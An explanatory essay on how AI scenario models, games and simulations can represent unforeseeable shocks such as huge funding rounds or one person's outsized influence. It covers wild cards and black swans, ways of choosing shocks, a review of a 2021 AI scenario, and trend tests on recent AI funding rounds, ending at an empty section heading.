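# Representing unforeseeable shocks, such as sudden funding or one person's influence, in AI scenario models

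## What counts as a shock in an AI scenario model

People planning for the future of artificial intelligence often prepare using scenarios, which describe courses of events that could happen rather than give a single forecast. A scenario model is any structured way of producing such futures, whether a set of written scenarios, a game or a quantitative simulation. Every scenario model has a baseline, the course it follows when nothing unusual happens. A shock is an event that the model's own rules do not produce and that moves the model sharply off the baseline. Some of the events that could matter most to AI may be shocks, such as an enormous funding round or one person who turns out to have unusual influence.

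Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which four teams, playing two governments and two technology companies, race to develop advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024 and lists what the game simulates badly. The company teams represent big firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although small start-ups were by then leading the most innovative work. Start-ups entered the game only as "shock events", with no role in the larger story. The game's designers also cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as hard to model because of his growing role at the company and his efforts to raise trillions of dollars.

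They had not expected Altman's rise, but in the same passage they mention a development they had expected and also found hard to model, the growth of firms that promote open-source models, such as Mistral AI and Meta. Lack of foresight was therefore only part of the difficulty. A designer can expect a development and still be unable to represent it because the model has no team, variable or rule for it.

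### What the models are for

Whether a shock belongs in a model depends largely on what the model is for. Herman Kahn and other strategists at RAND, the American research organisation, pioneered written scenarios in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell made the method famous by coming through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its rivals. Written scenarios prepare decision-makers for cases that are plausible but not necessarily likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares this with defence planning, where planners may argue about the odds of a crisis over Taiwan but don't wait for agreement before working out a response. A shock can therefore belong in a set of written scenarios because it would catch people badly unprepared, even if nobody can say how probable it is.

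A game adds players who respond to events. Militaries have long used wargames to train officers and explore possible conflicts, and policy analysts use them to draw out experts' assumptions or look for new options. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, though its designers also use it to explore futures. A facilitator runs it, tells players what happens and often decides outcomes. In a game like this, a shock is mainly a way to find out what people do when their plan stops working.

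Simulations require shocks to be defined more precisely. The best-known ones in AI are compute-centric models, which project progress from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computing capacity that developers use to train AI systems. These models typically produce a date or a spread of dates. A shock changes that spread only if the modeller gives it a rate (how often this kind of shock is expected to occur per year) and a size (how far each one moves a variable). Since investment is one of the inputs, a sudden trillion-dollar funding round would break one of the trends that the model extends.

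### What anyone can know beforehand

How far a designer can supply those numbers depends on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that can't. There are two ways to measure risk. Anyone can work out the chances for a fair die from its equal faces, but an insurer has to count past cases to find the chance of a house fire. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory forms an estimate of the outcome, and probably of how good that estimate is, but the situation is too particular for there to be enough similar cases to count. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, with cases at every point between the insurable fire and the unique decision.

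A designer of AI scenarios faces three kinds of events. The first kind has a probability that can be estimated at least roughly from records, such as the chance that some AI company raises more than a given sum next year. The second kind is easy to describe but very hard to assign a probability, such as one particular founder setting out to raise trillions and succeeding. The third kind consists of events that nobody has described.

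Writers often use the phrase "radical uncertainty" for that last case alone, which is narrower than its best-known users intend. Kay and King (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, contrast it with "resolvable" uncertainty, which a person can remove by looking something up or represent with a known probability distribution. Radical uncertainty covers everything else, including the unimaginable, but Kay and King care more about the huge range of possibilities between the unimaginable and events with known odds, such as a long losing streak at roulette. King, in his summary of the book, says the idea goes "much further" than unknown unknowns. Most of the shocks that a designer might consider probably fall in that middle range, where people can describe and debate an event but the evidence doesn't support any particular probability for it.

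King and Kay, in a note on *Radical Uncertainty*, think it misguided to suppose that people attach a probability to every possible future event, and warn that the habit produces spurious precision. Designers of written scenarios and games therefore seem right not to make up probabilities for shocks, or at least seem to do little harm by leaving them out. The choice is harder in a simulation, because leaving an event out has the same effect on the results as giving it a probability of zero, which is also a made-up number.

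### Wild cards and black swans

A wild card is an unlikely, high-impact event that someone has thought of and can describe. Bengston (2023), in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, traces the usual definition (low probability, very high impact) to the 1990s and notes that not everyone accepts the "low probability" part. *Wild Cards* (2001), an Arlington Institute article that lists artificial intelligence among the possible triggers, also requires the event to be global, fast and beyond the control of any single institution, group or individual. That last condition is unsuitable here because it would exclude the events that gave the Intelligence Rising team trouble. A handful of investors can approve a funding round, and a founder's decision is under one individual's control. Bengston's looser account allows wild cards that result from somebody's plan.

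A black swan is a high-impact event that nobody using the model had thought of. Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term, gives such an event three attributes in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*: it lies outside regular expectations, it has an extreme impact, and afterwards people invent explanations that make it look predictable. In *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) distinguish two mistakes covered by "outside regular expectations". Their example is a gambler at an American roulette wheel, which has a 00 pocket that European wheels lack. The gambler may never have heard of American roulette, so 00 never crosses their mind, or may know both kinds of wheel but wrongly believe that this one is European and dismiss 00 as impossible. Europeans made the second mistake about the original black swans, since they had a proverbial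 idea of a black swan but were sure that no such bird existed.

Model builders need different remedies for wrongly dismissing an event and for failing to imagine it. If a designer considered an event and struck it off the list, a colleague can go back to the list and argue for putting the event back. Such an event is a wild card that was wrongly given a probability of zero. An event that nobody imagined was never on the list, and it makes sense to reserve the term "black swan" for events of this kind.

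A designer also cannot put a black swan into a model on purpose, because an event becomes a wild card once it is on a list. In the essay *Radical uncertainty*, which preceded the book, Kay (2016) recalls a reader who asked which black swans were most likely in the next five years. Kay replied that the reader had missed the point entirely.

### Instances and kinds

Some planning for real surprises is still possible, because people can foresee a kind of event without foreseeing a particular instance of it. COVID-19 is the standard example. King and Kay say that people knew pandemics were likely, but did not know enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Bengston classifies the same pandemic as a wild card "in plain sight", because epidemiologists had been warning of one for years. Both descriptions are correct, because the first is about a particular outbreak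 and the second is about outbreaks in general.

In 2020, the designer of an AI scenario model could hardly have predicted Altman's fundraising effort. But very large investments recur, as do situations in which one person's decisions matter far more than usual. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose decisions during the Cold War likely prevented nuclear conflict. A model can include "a very large round" or "a person in an unusually powerful position" without specifying who is involved.

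Thinking in kinds also corrects a common error. Single wild cards are rare, but according to Bengston people consistently underestimate how many there are in total. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a designer lists fifty unconnected events and gives each a 2% chance of happening in any one year. The chance that none of them happens in a year is 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 36%. Over five years it falls below 1%. On those figures a five-year scenario with no shocks in it, which looks like the cautious choice, describes a very improbable future. (Real events are often connected, and one can set off another. With the same 2% figures, that means more quiet years and worse bad ones.)

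Knight observed a century ago that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so an event can always be put in a class with others if one accepts a loose enough idea of similarity. Altman's trillions could be classed with private funding rounds for AI companies, national infrastructure programmes, or grand announcements by founders, many of which come to much less than the headline figure. Each class would give a different frequency and typical size, so the designer's choice of class settles much of the answer. Knight also mentions the option of classifying by the person making the estimate. If the events an expert rated "one in twenty" have happened about one time in twenty over a long record, that is some evidence for the expert's next such estimate, even when the event itself resembles nothing before it. Few people who build AI scenarios are likely to have such a record.

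### A shock to one model is routine in another

Taleb warns in a footnote against looking for an "objective" black swan. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Whether an event counts as a shock similarly depends on the model and its rules.

In Intelligence Rising, a successful start-up is a shock because of which actors the designers chose as teams. They chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. The most important start-up was therefore part of a larger company's team from the beginning, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, could not easily gain independent influence. The designers argued for having few teams because a few companies and governments hold so much of the power over AI that extra actors might change little. That argument is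 hard to reconcile with their remark about small start-ups leading the field. If the game had included a team of founders and a team of investors, Altman's fundraising would have been an ordinary move instead of a shock.

A shock can change a scenario model's rules or disturb the path a scenario takes under them. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a method that starts from a table in which experts (simulated ones, in this case) record how strongly each factor, such as strict climate policy or the spread of renewable energy, influences the others. A "structural" shock alters this table, while a "dynamic" shock disturbs the path at some point without changing the table. The disturbances in that paper can be quite small, but the distinction also applies to large ones. If a model already has a rule for how money affects AI progress,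 a sudden trillion dollars is a dynamic shock. The discovery that money no longer limits progress would be a structural shock, and running the old rules with a bigger budget would not reveal it. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) extends the same kind of method and separates rare outcomes by their source: the luck of a particular run, a set of extreme conditions that the modeller assumed together, or doubt about the model's structure. A startling result from assumed extreme conditions mostly reflects those assumptions.

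Sometimes it is right to widen the model until the shock becomes an ordinary outcome. A modeller can add investors who occasionally make very large bets, so that the model's rules can produce the sudden funding round. But someone still has to decide how often those bets happen and how large they are, so the judgement moves from the event to the settings. A wider model also takes more work to build and run, and some events will still fall outside it.

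### Which, when and how large

A designer who adds a shock therefore has three choices to make, and the evidence may not settle any of them.

One question is which shock to use. Twelve of the fifteen National Planning Scenarios from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, concerned terrorism. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), this skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. The list would have been skewed even if all twelve scenarios were realistic.

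The timing of a shock also matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that a spectacular cyberattack could be a "Sputnik moment" that alarms governments into action, but that if it comes too late in the race, there will probably be no chance to catch up. So a designer could draw a lesson about how governments respond or how they fail, depending on whether the same attack comes early or late in the game.

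Size may be the least precisely defined of the three. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and Altman sought trillions. Both fit the description "a large injection of money into AI", though they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

A result is arbitrary if it depends on one of these choices and the designer had no good reason for that choice. The danger grows when the same people make all the choices and then interpret the results. The Intelligence Rising team acknowledge that they helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and that they pushed its stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to.

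An arbitrary choice is still arbitrary if it turns out well. The same team set AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, partly so that players would leave thinking progress might be quicker than they had expected, and partly to keep the geopolitics familiar. Years later they found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate. Because they had not chosen it for accuracy, its success is no reason to trust the next number they choose the same way.

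## Choosing which shocks to include

Nobody can model every possible shock, so a designer needs a way of choosing that other people can check. One workable procedure is to collect many candidate events, write down which variable in the model each would change, merge candidates that have the same effect, and keep those that could change a model user's decision.

This procedure leaves judging plausibility until late so that no one rejects an event before working out what it would do. In 1940 the future general Matthew Ridgway wrote a wargame about a surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Bengston recounts that Ridgway's fellow officers refused to play it because they thought the attack too improbable.

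### How often scenario builders leave shocks out

Van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt (2005) searched 22 scenario studies for discontinuities, meaning breaks with past trends. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) gives their counts. Eleven of the 22 studies included a discontinuity. Of these, seven explored the future in general and four supported a particular decision. Ten of the eleven came from an intuitive process, such as group discussion. None of the studies based on computer models included a discontinuity.

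The sample is small and more than twenty years old. Half is also a generous figure, because according to Bengston it includes gradual discontinuities as well as abrupt ones. A 1999 review of 20 scenario studies of American national security, which the European Environment Agency also describes, similarly found that all 20 mostly extrapolated the worries of the day. In his thesis, *Writing on the Wall*, van Notten (2005) concluded that scenario builders don't routinely consider discontinuity, although disruption is common in history.

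*Global Discontinuity* (Rothman, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) gives four reasons why scenario builders tend to leave out shocks, a habit it calls "continuity bias", a phrase Raskin and Swart had used in *Excluded Futures* (2020). Many scenario builders believe that change is gradual, or hope that surprises cancel out over time. Scientists are wary of anything that looks like speculation. Governments take part in official scenarios and have to agree on them, which removes the awkward ones. Finally, the usual models consist of smooth equations fitted to the past, which can't produce a sudden change.

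These reasons come from the authors' experience of scenario projects, not from a count. Raskin also co-wrote the only set of scenarios credited in the paper with taking discontinuity seriously. But the point about equations fits the 2005 survey well, and it should worry anyone who builds compute-centric models of AI. Political pressure probably matters less for AI scenarios, since individuals and small non-profits write many of the best-known ones.

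The most popular way of writing scenarios may add to the problem. Most practitioners pick the two forces they consider most important and most uncertain, then cross them to get four futures. An AI team might cross fast or slow progress with rivalry or cooperation between governments. Two governments that share safety research while sabotaging each other's data centres would fit neither rivalry nor cooperation. Postma and Liebl (2005), as summarised by the European Environment Agency, think the method tends to exclude such developments because they look inconsistent.

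### When a gradual scenario is reasonable

Leaving shocks out can still be the right choice, partly because past trends already include past shocks. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was very large for an AI start-up at the time, and such investments are now in the data modellers use to calculate growth rates. A designer who adds more of them on top of the trend counts them twice.

Many shocks also fade. After the 2008 recession, many scenario analysts concluded that short-lived events have little effect on long-term patterns. Rothman and colleagues criticize this conclusion, but their definition of a discontinuity excludes temporary disturbances after which a system returns to its earlier path. Both sides could therefore agree to ignore a shock if the affected variable will return to trend before any decision depends on it, though they disagree about how many shocks fade that quickly.

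Shocks are least likely to cancel out when they are few and very large, because one trillion-dollar investment may have no opposite to balance it. They are also less likely to cancel out when their order matters. If the lab that leads in one crucial year can use its lead to stay ahead, good luck in a later year may not help its rivals.

### Collecting candidates

The easiest way to find candidate shocks is to start from an existing list. In 1992 the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, BIPE Conseil in France and the Institute for the Future in California published *Wild Cards: A Multinational Perspective*. The American futurist John Petersen later wrote *Out of the Blue*, a book about big surprises and how to anticipate them. Such lists save time and include events that a group of AI specialists would not think of.

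People who compile lists of possible shocks tend to prefer vivid events that would hit everyone at once. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) suggests solar flares that wipe out satellite communications, nearly limitless fusion power, quantum computers that break encryption, a synthetic biology accident and a runaway cascade of space debris. All five deserve thought, but none is an investment or one person's decision.

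Designers can also commission a list for their own field. Bengston describes a project on European transport in which Hauptman and colleagues scanned publications, interviewed experts and held brainstorming sessions, then surveyed experts to choose and rate 14 wild cards. The work took a lot of busy people's time and was done only once, so the list has presumably become less current. Less expert sources can also help. A European Commission project collected wild cards from science fiction, and a committee of the Finnish parliament ran a public writing competition on surprising futures that drew 132 short stories.

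Another approach is to search for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous hints of possible change. The management theorist Igor Ansoff proposed in the 1970s that companies monitor them. In AI, a weak signal could be an unusually large order for power equipment, or a founder's repeated visits to sovereign wealth funds. Weak signals are hard to distinguish from noise. There were hints of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but they were mixed in with thousands of irrelevant ones, and they are much easier to pick out now than they were in 1941. People who rely on weak signals are also likely to miss what a few people settle in private, including many funding rounds and boardroom decisions.

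In a premortem, the people who made a plan assume that it has already gone badly wrong, and each writes down why. For a scenario, the instruction might be "It is 2031 and our scenario was useless. What happened?" In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes an executive who blamed a project's imagined failure on lack of time before an important company review. Nobody had mentioned time during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The method seems good at drawing out what somebody in the room already knows but hasn't said.

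The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the 1989 experiment behind that figure gave about 30% more reasons, but the experiment did not assess whether those reasons were any good. A longer list of uncertain quality is still useful at this stage, because the later steps will shorten it.

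Bias in the answers is a bigger problem. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a series of studies in which premortems reduced overconfidence but also led people to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. A scenario team will probably think of a war over Taiwan before it thinks of a mistake in its own investment equation. Running the premortem a second time, and accepting only failures that would be the team's own fault, might correct for this.

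### Translating and merging

The designer then turns each event into a change in one of the model's variables. For example, "A founder raises a trillion dollars" becomes a rise in one lab's spending on computing power, and "Washington tightens export controls" becomes a fall in the number of chips that Chinese labs can buy. For each event, the designer should record which variable changes, in which direction, by roughly how much and for how long.

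Some events can't be included because the model has nothing to represent them, as with the start-ups in Intelligence Rising. The designer can then extend the model or record that it can't represent the event. Forcing the event into the nearest available variable is worse, because readers will think the model covers it.

Many candidate shocks look alike once they are translated into changes in the model's variables. Suppose a trailing lab has 10 units of computing power, the leader has 40 and a third lab has 20. The trailing lab could triple its computing power through a very large funding round, a state subsidy or a merger with the third lab. These events form an effect group, which is a set of shocks with different causes that change the same variable by a similar amount. One entry, "a trailing lab triples its computing power", can represent all of them.

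Combining events that have the same effect shortens the list and stops a designer from dismissing them one at a time. If the round has a 4% chance of happening in a given year, the subsidy 3% and the merger 2% (invented figures), each looks small enough to ignore, but the combined entry has a chance of nearly 9% a year if they are independent. The combined entry also covers causes the designer didn't think of that might have the same effect, such as a bequest from a billionaire or a cheap new chip. The Strategist similarly recommends preparing for effects, because the causes of a major shock will be unique and hard to predict.

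But the three causes differ in ways the single number doesn't show. The merger moves 20 units from one owner to another, so the total across the three labs stays at 70. The funding round raises the total to 90 if there are chips to buy. If chips are scarce, the funded lab gets them at the expense of other customers, perhaps including the leader. A merger can also take effect on the day it closes, whereas a lab with new funding must first turn the money into data centres.

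The causes also differ in who ends up in charge. New investors may want seats on the board, or may leave a popular founder with more power. A government that pays for the chips may expect to decide who can use the resulting models. After a merger, the buyer's managers may replace the lab's. Rivals will also respond differently. After a private round, they could seek money from their own investors, while a subsidy could lead another government to fund a competing lab. A merger removes one competitor and may end up in court.

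Whether to merge shocks with different causes into one entry depends on what the simulation is for. If it is meant only to estimate when some lab will be able to train a model of a given size, one entry is probably enough, provided that the designer allows for the different delays and for where the chips come from. If it is meant to explore who will control advanced AI, or how a race between governments will go, the designer has to split the entry by cause. The split is hard to avoid in a game because the players will want to know who paid.

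### Keeping what could change a decision

For each remaining entry, the designer writes down what the model's user would do on the baseline and what they would do if they knew the shock was coming. If the answers match, the designer can drop the entry. For example, an agency deciding how many AI labs to inspect plans for two on the baseline. If a trailing lab could triple its computing power within a year, the agency may need trained inspectors ready for a third, so the designer keeps that shock. Even a large shock that widens the leader's lead might not change the agency's plan.

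The Strategist also suggests asking what you would regret not having done before a shock. This helps because it focuses attention on choices people can make now, and an action that looks sensible under several shocks is probably worth taking anyway.

Selecting shocks by whether they change a decision can go wrong when nobody can see a response. Managers may reject scenarios that contain threats with no viable answer, according to Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), cited by the European Environment Agency. A designer who wants to please them could drop the most serious shocks on the grounds that they change no decision. It makes sense to ask first whether earlier preparation would create a response. If a simulation produces dates for others to use, the designer may not know which decisions depend on it, and the practical test is whether the shock moves the dates far enough to matter to a typical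 user.

### A scenario from 2021

An old scenario gives some idea of what the procedure would have caught. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could, took it as given, wrote 2023, and carried on. This method almost inevitably excludes wild cards, since any particular one will probably not happen in a given year. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

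"What 2026 Looks Like" diverged from reality less than its author expected. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) breaks the story's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions, and its yearly scores add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The figures are rough, because one person did the scoring in about an hour, mostly by intuition. They are still impressive for a story without shocks, and they support using gradual scenarios for periods of a few years. Five of the seven errors were in 2024, the last year scored.

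A list of shocks made in 2021 could have included several of the things that Kokotajlo missed. He wrote of "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won. A victory for the other party is hardly a wild card, but it may have mattered to the rest of the story. Kokotajlo also expected technology companies to keep using their moderation to favour the left. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says that this became unfashionable and that some companies switched sides to support Trump. He expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but nearly all of them were late. Large construction projects often are, so "the factories come two years late" would have been an easy entry to write.

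In the 2021 story, the internet splits into ideological territories, and Mormons set up a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. Kokotajlo told Collier that, instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter. Many left-wing users stayed, so the territories didn't really form. A list of shocks from 2021 might not have named Musk, but "a very rich person buys a major platform and changes its rules" is easy to describe, and rich people have been buying newspapers for generations. This shock would belong in an effect group with a forced sale and a boardroom coup, since each changes who sets the rules on a platform that people already use.

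In other cases Kokotajlo predicted the right event but the wrong date. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay announcing his next scenario, notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as he had predicted, and that AI did well at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. Running the scenario with the same events at earlier and later dates would have helped in both cases, while adding more events to the list would not have.

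Some of Kokotajlo's errors involved no event that a list of shocks could have included. The flood of AI propaganda he feared did not arrive, or at least not on the scale he described (he remains unsure how much there is). Lists of wild cards contain things that happen, so they are a poor guide to expected trends that fail to develop, though a premortem might have raised the possibility. He also misjudged how the technology would develop, expecting companies to create AI agents by training language models on games, when they used mathematics, coding and web research. He expected assistants to play video games with their users, too, and now says he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side, because processing video is expensive and the feature would bring in little money.

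None of these errors looks like a black swan. The nearest candidate is probably "spiralism", a quasi-mystical set of ideas that spread among chatbots and their users in 2025. Kokotajlo had foreseen the general kind of event, in which chatbots and people develop a shared story about what chatbots are and want, but he says he did not foresee the feedback loop, in which people post the chatbots' answers online and the posts become training data for later models.

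The scorer had the impression that technical predictions did better than predictions about society, and several of the missed events that could have been listed in advance concern elections, ownership and government policy. A team of AI specialists should therefore probably spend more time collecting possible shocks in those areas than it naturally would. But the procedure looks better in hindsight than it would have in 2021, because a list long enough to include all these events would also have included many that never happened, and the designer would have had to choose among them without knowing which were which.

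No investor or founder changes the course of Kokotajlo's story, and the scores also can't show what he lost by leaving such shocks out. They cover only the predictions he made, so omitting an important event doesn't lower his score. To find such omissions, a reviewer would have to start from a history of the period and check which turning points are missing from the scenario.

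## Estimating how often very large funding rounds come and what they change

Very large investments are among the few AI shocks that anyone can count, because companies tend to announce them. The count depends on which investments the designer includes. The record below covers outside investment in companies whose main business is training general-purpose AI models. It excludes what Google and Meta spend on their own models, as well as investment in data and self-driving companies, some of which raised billions in the same years.

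| Date | Deal | Headline sum | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $1 billion | Counts towards a later total of $13 billion |
| 2021 | Microsoft in OpenAI | About $2 billion, reported only in 2023 | Same |
| April 2022 | Anthropic, mostly from the crypto exchange FTX | $580 million | Paid before FTX went bankrupt |
| January 2023 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $10 billion, according to the press | Spread over several years |
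| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Announced as raised |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, led by SoftBank | $40 billion | Instalments, the last in December 2025 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | $110 billion | $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion came with conditions |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Announced as raised |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's stock-market debut and a private share sale | $119.5 billion | Closed |

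Reported funding figures can refer to announced, committed or delivered money. Announced money is a figure in a press release, committed money is what an investor has signed a contract to pay, sometimes on conditions, and delivered money has arrived. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion by 2023, and its accounts show that it had paid $11.6 billion of that by September 2025. That same month Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Five months later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put Nvidia's part of the new round at $30 billion. A scenario designer who had used the $100 billion figure would have overstated Nvidia's investment by a factor of about three.

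Even after the money arrives, a funding round can have several correct totals. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share sale at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81.3 billion, which AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) called the largest stock-market debut on record. By the time the sale closed two days later, the banks running it had used an option to buy more shares, raising the total to $93.5 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies had also bought $26 billion of shares privately, according to Anthropic (2026). Existing shareholders received almost $2 billion of the combined total, so about $117.6 billion reached the company.

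### What became of Altman's trillions

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was trying to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's chip-making. No fund of that size has appeared. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That November Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. This was money OpenAI had promised to pay its suppliers, not money it had raised. The largest sum any AI lab has received at one time, Anthropic's $117.6 billion, is about 2% of what Altman reportedly wanted.

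The trillions did turn up, just not in one place. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, a running estimate built from the venture database Crunchbase and company filings, adds up private AI funding and the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Its total since the start of 2025 is nearly $1.8 trillion, although some of the capital spending has nothing to do with AI. A scenario written in 2024 in which trillions poured into AI would have been roughly right about the total and wrong to hand it to one founder. That mistake would do more harm in a model of a race between labs than in one that produces dates. (How much of OpenAI's fundraising depended on Altman personally is a separate question, about replaceability.)

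### Telling a shock from a trend

Funding has grown so fast that record-sized rounds are almost routine. The 2021, 2023 and 2025 deals each set a record, as did two in 2026. Record size alone is therefore not enough to make a round count as a shock.

One way to test whether a funding round was a shock is to plot the largest round of each year on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line. The designer fits a line to the years before the round in question, extends it by a year, and calls the round a shock only if it exceeds the projected amount by a factor chosen beforehand. A factor of three seems reasonable. If the largest round doubles every year, a round three times the projected amount has arrived about a year and a half early.

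Applied to the record above, with 2020 left blank for want of a comparable deal, the test gives these results.

| Year | Largest round | Trend from earlier years | Round divided by trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10 billion | $0.8 billion | 12 |
| 2024 | $6.6 billion | $5.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2025 | $40 billion | $9.2 billion | 4.3 |
| 2026 | $119.5 billion | $33 billion | 3.6 |

Microsoft's 2023 investment passes easily, and would still pass if the designer left out the 2021 payment, which few people knew about at the time. SoftBank's 2025 round also passes. The 2026 result is much less robust. Without the private sale, Anthropic's public share sale is 2.8 times the trend and fails. OpenAI's February round passes at 3.3 times the trend, but fails if Amazon's conditional $35 billion is excluded. If the designer starts the trend line in 2023, on the grounds that ChatGPT changed the market,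 the trend for 2026 rises to $55 billion and nothing that year passes, so even the largest stock-market debut in history may have been in line with the trend.

Each round must be compared with a line fitted only to earlier years. A line fitted to every year from 2019 to 2026 shows the largest round doubling annually, and no round reaches three times the line's value for its year, not even Microsoft's in 2023. The shocks don't stand out because the line was fitted to them too. This is the statistical version of Taleb's complaint that extreme events look predictable afterwards.

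The margin of three is "fixed beforehand" only for future rounds, because anyone who picks a margin in December 2026 already knows which famous past rounds it will catch. For past rounds, the designer should therefore try several margins. A margin of two adds 2026 to the list whether the line starts in 2019 or in 2023, while a margin of five leaves only 2023.

The two clear cases are 2023 and 2025. No round between 2020 and 2022 reached three times the 2019 deal, so there were two shocks in seven years, or about 0.3 a year. This estimate is very uncertain because there are so few cases. The usual 90% range runs from one shock in twenty years to nearly one a year, and it assumes that the rate stays constant, which it may not. A simulation that draws repeated funding shocks should use the whole range.

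### Why the last record is a poor guide to the next

Funding rounds seem to have heavy tails, which means that extreme sizes are rare but not rare enough to ignore, and a single round can be larger than most of the others combined. Adult height, by contrast, has thin tails, so the tallest person in a crowd hardly affects the average. AIAIAI.FYI puts private AI funding at $242 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and an estimated $143.5 billion for the second. OpenAI's February round equals about 45% of the first figure, and Anthropic's May round about 45% of the second.

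The simplest heavy-tailed rule is a power law. Above some minimum size m, the chance that a round exceeds x is

P(size > x) = (m / x)^α

where α says how quickly large rounds become rare. Suppose somebody breaks the current record of $119.5 billion, and take that record as m. If α is 1, there is a 50% chance that the new record is more than double the old one and a 12% chance that it exceeds a trillion dollars. If α is 2, those chances fall to 25% and 1.4%. Nine deals can't settle which value is right, so the probability of a trillion-dollar round is uncertain by a factor of eight or so before anyone has argued about AI at all.

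A short history of funding rounds probably contains none of the rarest and largest ones, so its average is likely to be too low. A designer who caps funding shocks at the largest round to date is assuming that no larger round is possible.

The size of a funding round must have a ceiling, though. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI expected global capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the spending. Raising a trillion dollars for one lab would probably require a new kind of investor, such as a government. The model's designer can cut the power law off at a stated sum, give the reason, and rerun the model with a different cut-off.

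### From dollars to chips

For a funding round, the variable to change is usually computing power. Anthropic's $117.6 billion is a good example to work through because the company has the money.

The first step is the share that goes on computing. Epoch AI's estimates, which the blog Awesome Capital (2026) summarises, put computing at 57% to 70% of spending at three AI companies. Anthropic was at the top of that range in 2025, with $6.8 billion out of $9.7 billion. If it spends the new money in the same proportion, about $82 billion goes on computing. (The proportion for extra money could well be different. A company doesn't need more accountants because it has sold more shares.)

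In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Spread over two years, the $82 billion from Anthropic's share sale would double that budget. But a budget that grows fourfold each year doubles in six months, and keeping up that pace would take about $160 billion a year by autumn 2027. The share sale may therefore do no more than keep Anthropic on its existing path. Adding it to a model that already extends the trend would count the money twice.

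The amount of computing power that new funding can rent can vary by a factor of three, depending on the price. Epoch AI measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew that year from about 400,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million. That is roughly $15,000 per H100 equivalent for a year. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI, plus part of another. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, so the yearly price could be as high as $50,000 each. Chips available immediately seem to cost much more than chips ordered well ahead. An extra $41 billion a year would rent 2.7 million H100 equivalents at the lower price and about 800,000 at the higher one.

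The delay before new money adds computing capacity depends on the same choice. A lab that rents a running data centre can start almost immediately. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Anthropic's large contracts with Amazon and Google, however, add capacity over several years. A single delay applied to all new funding would therefore be wrong for most of it.

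### When chips are scarce

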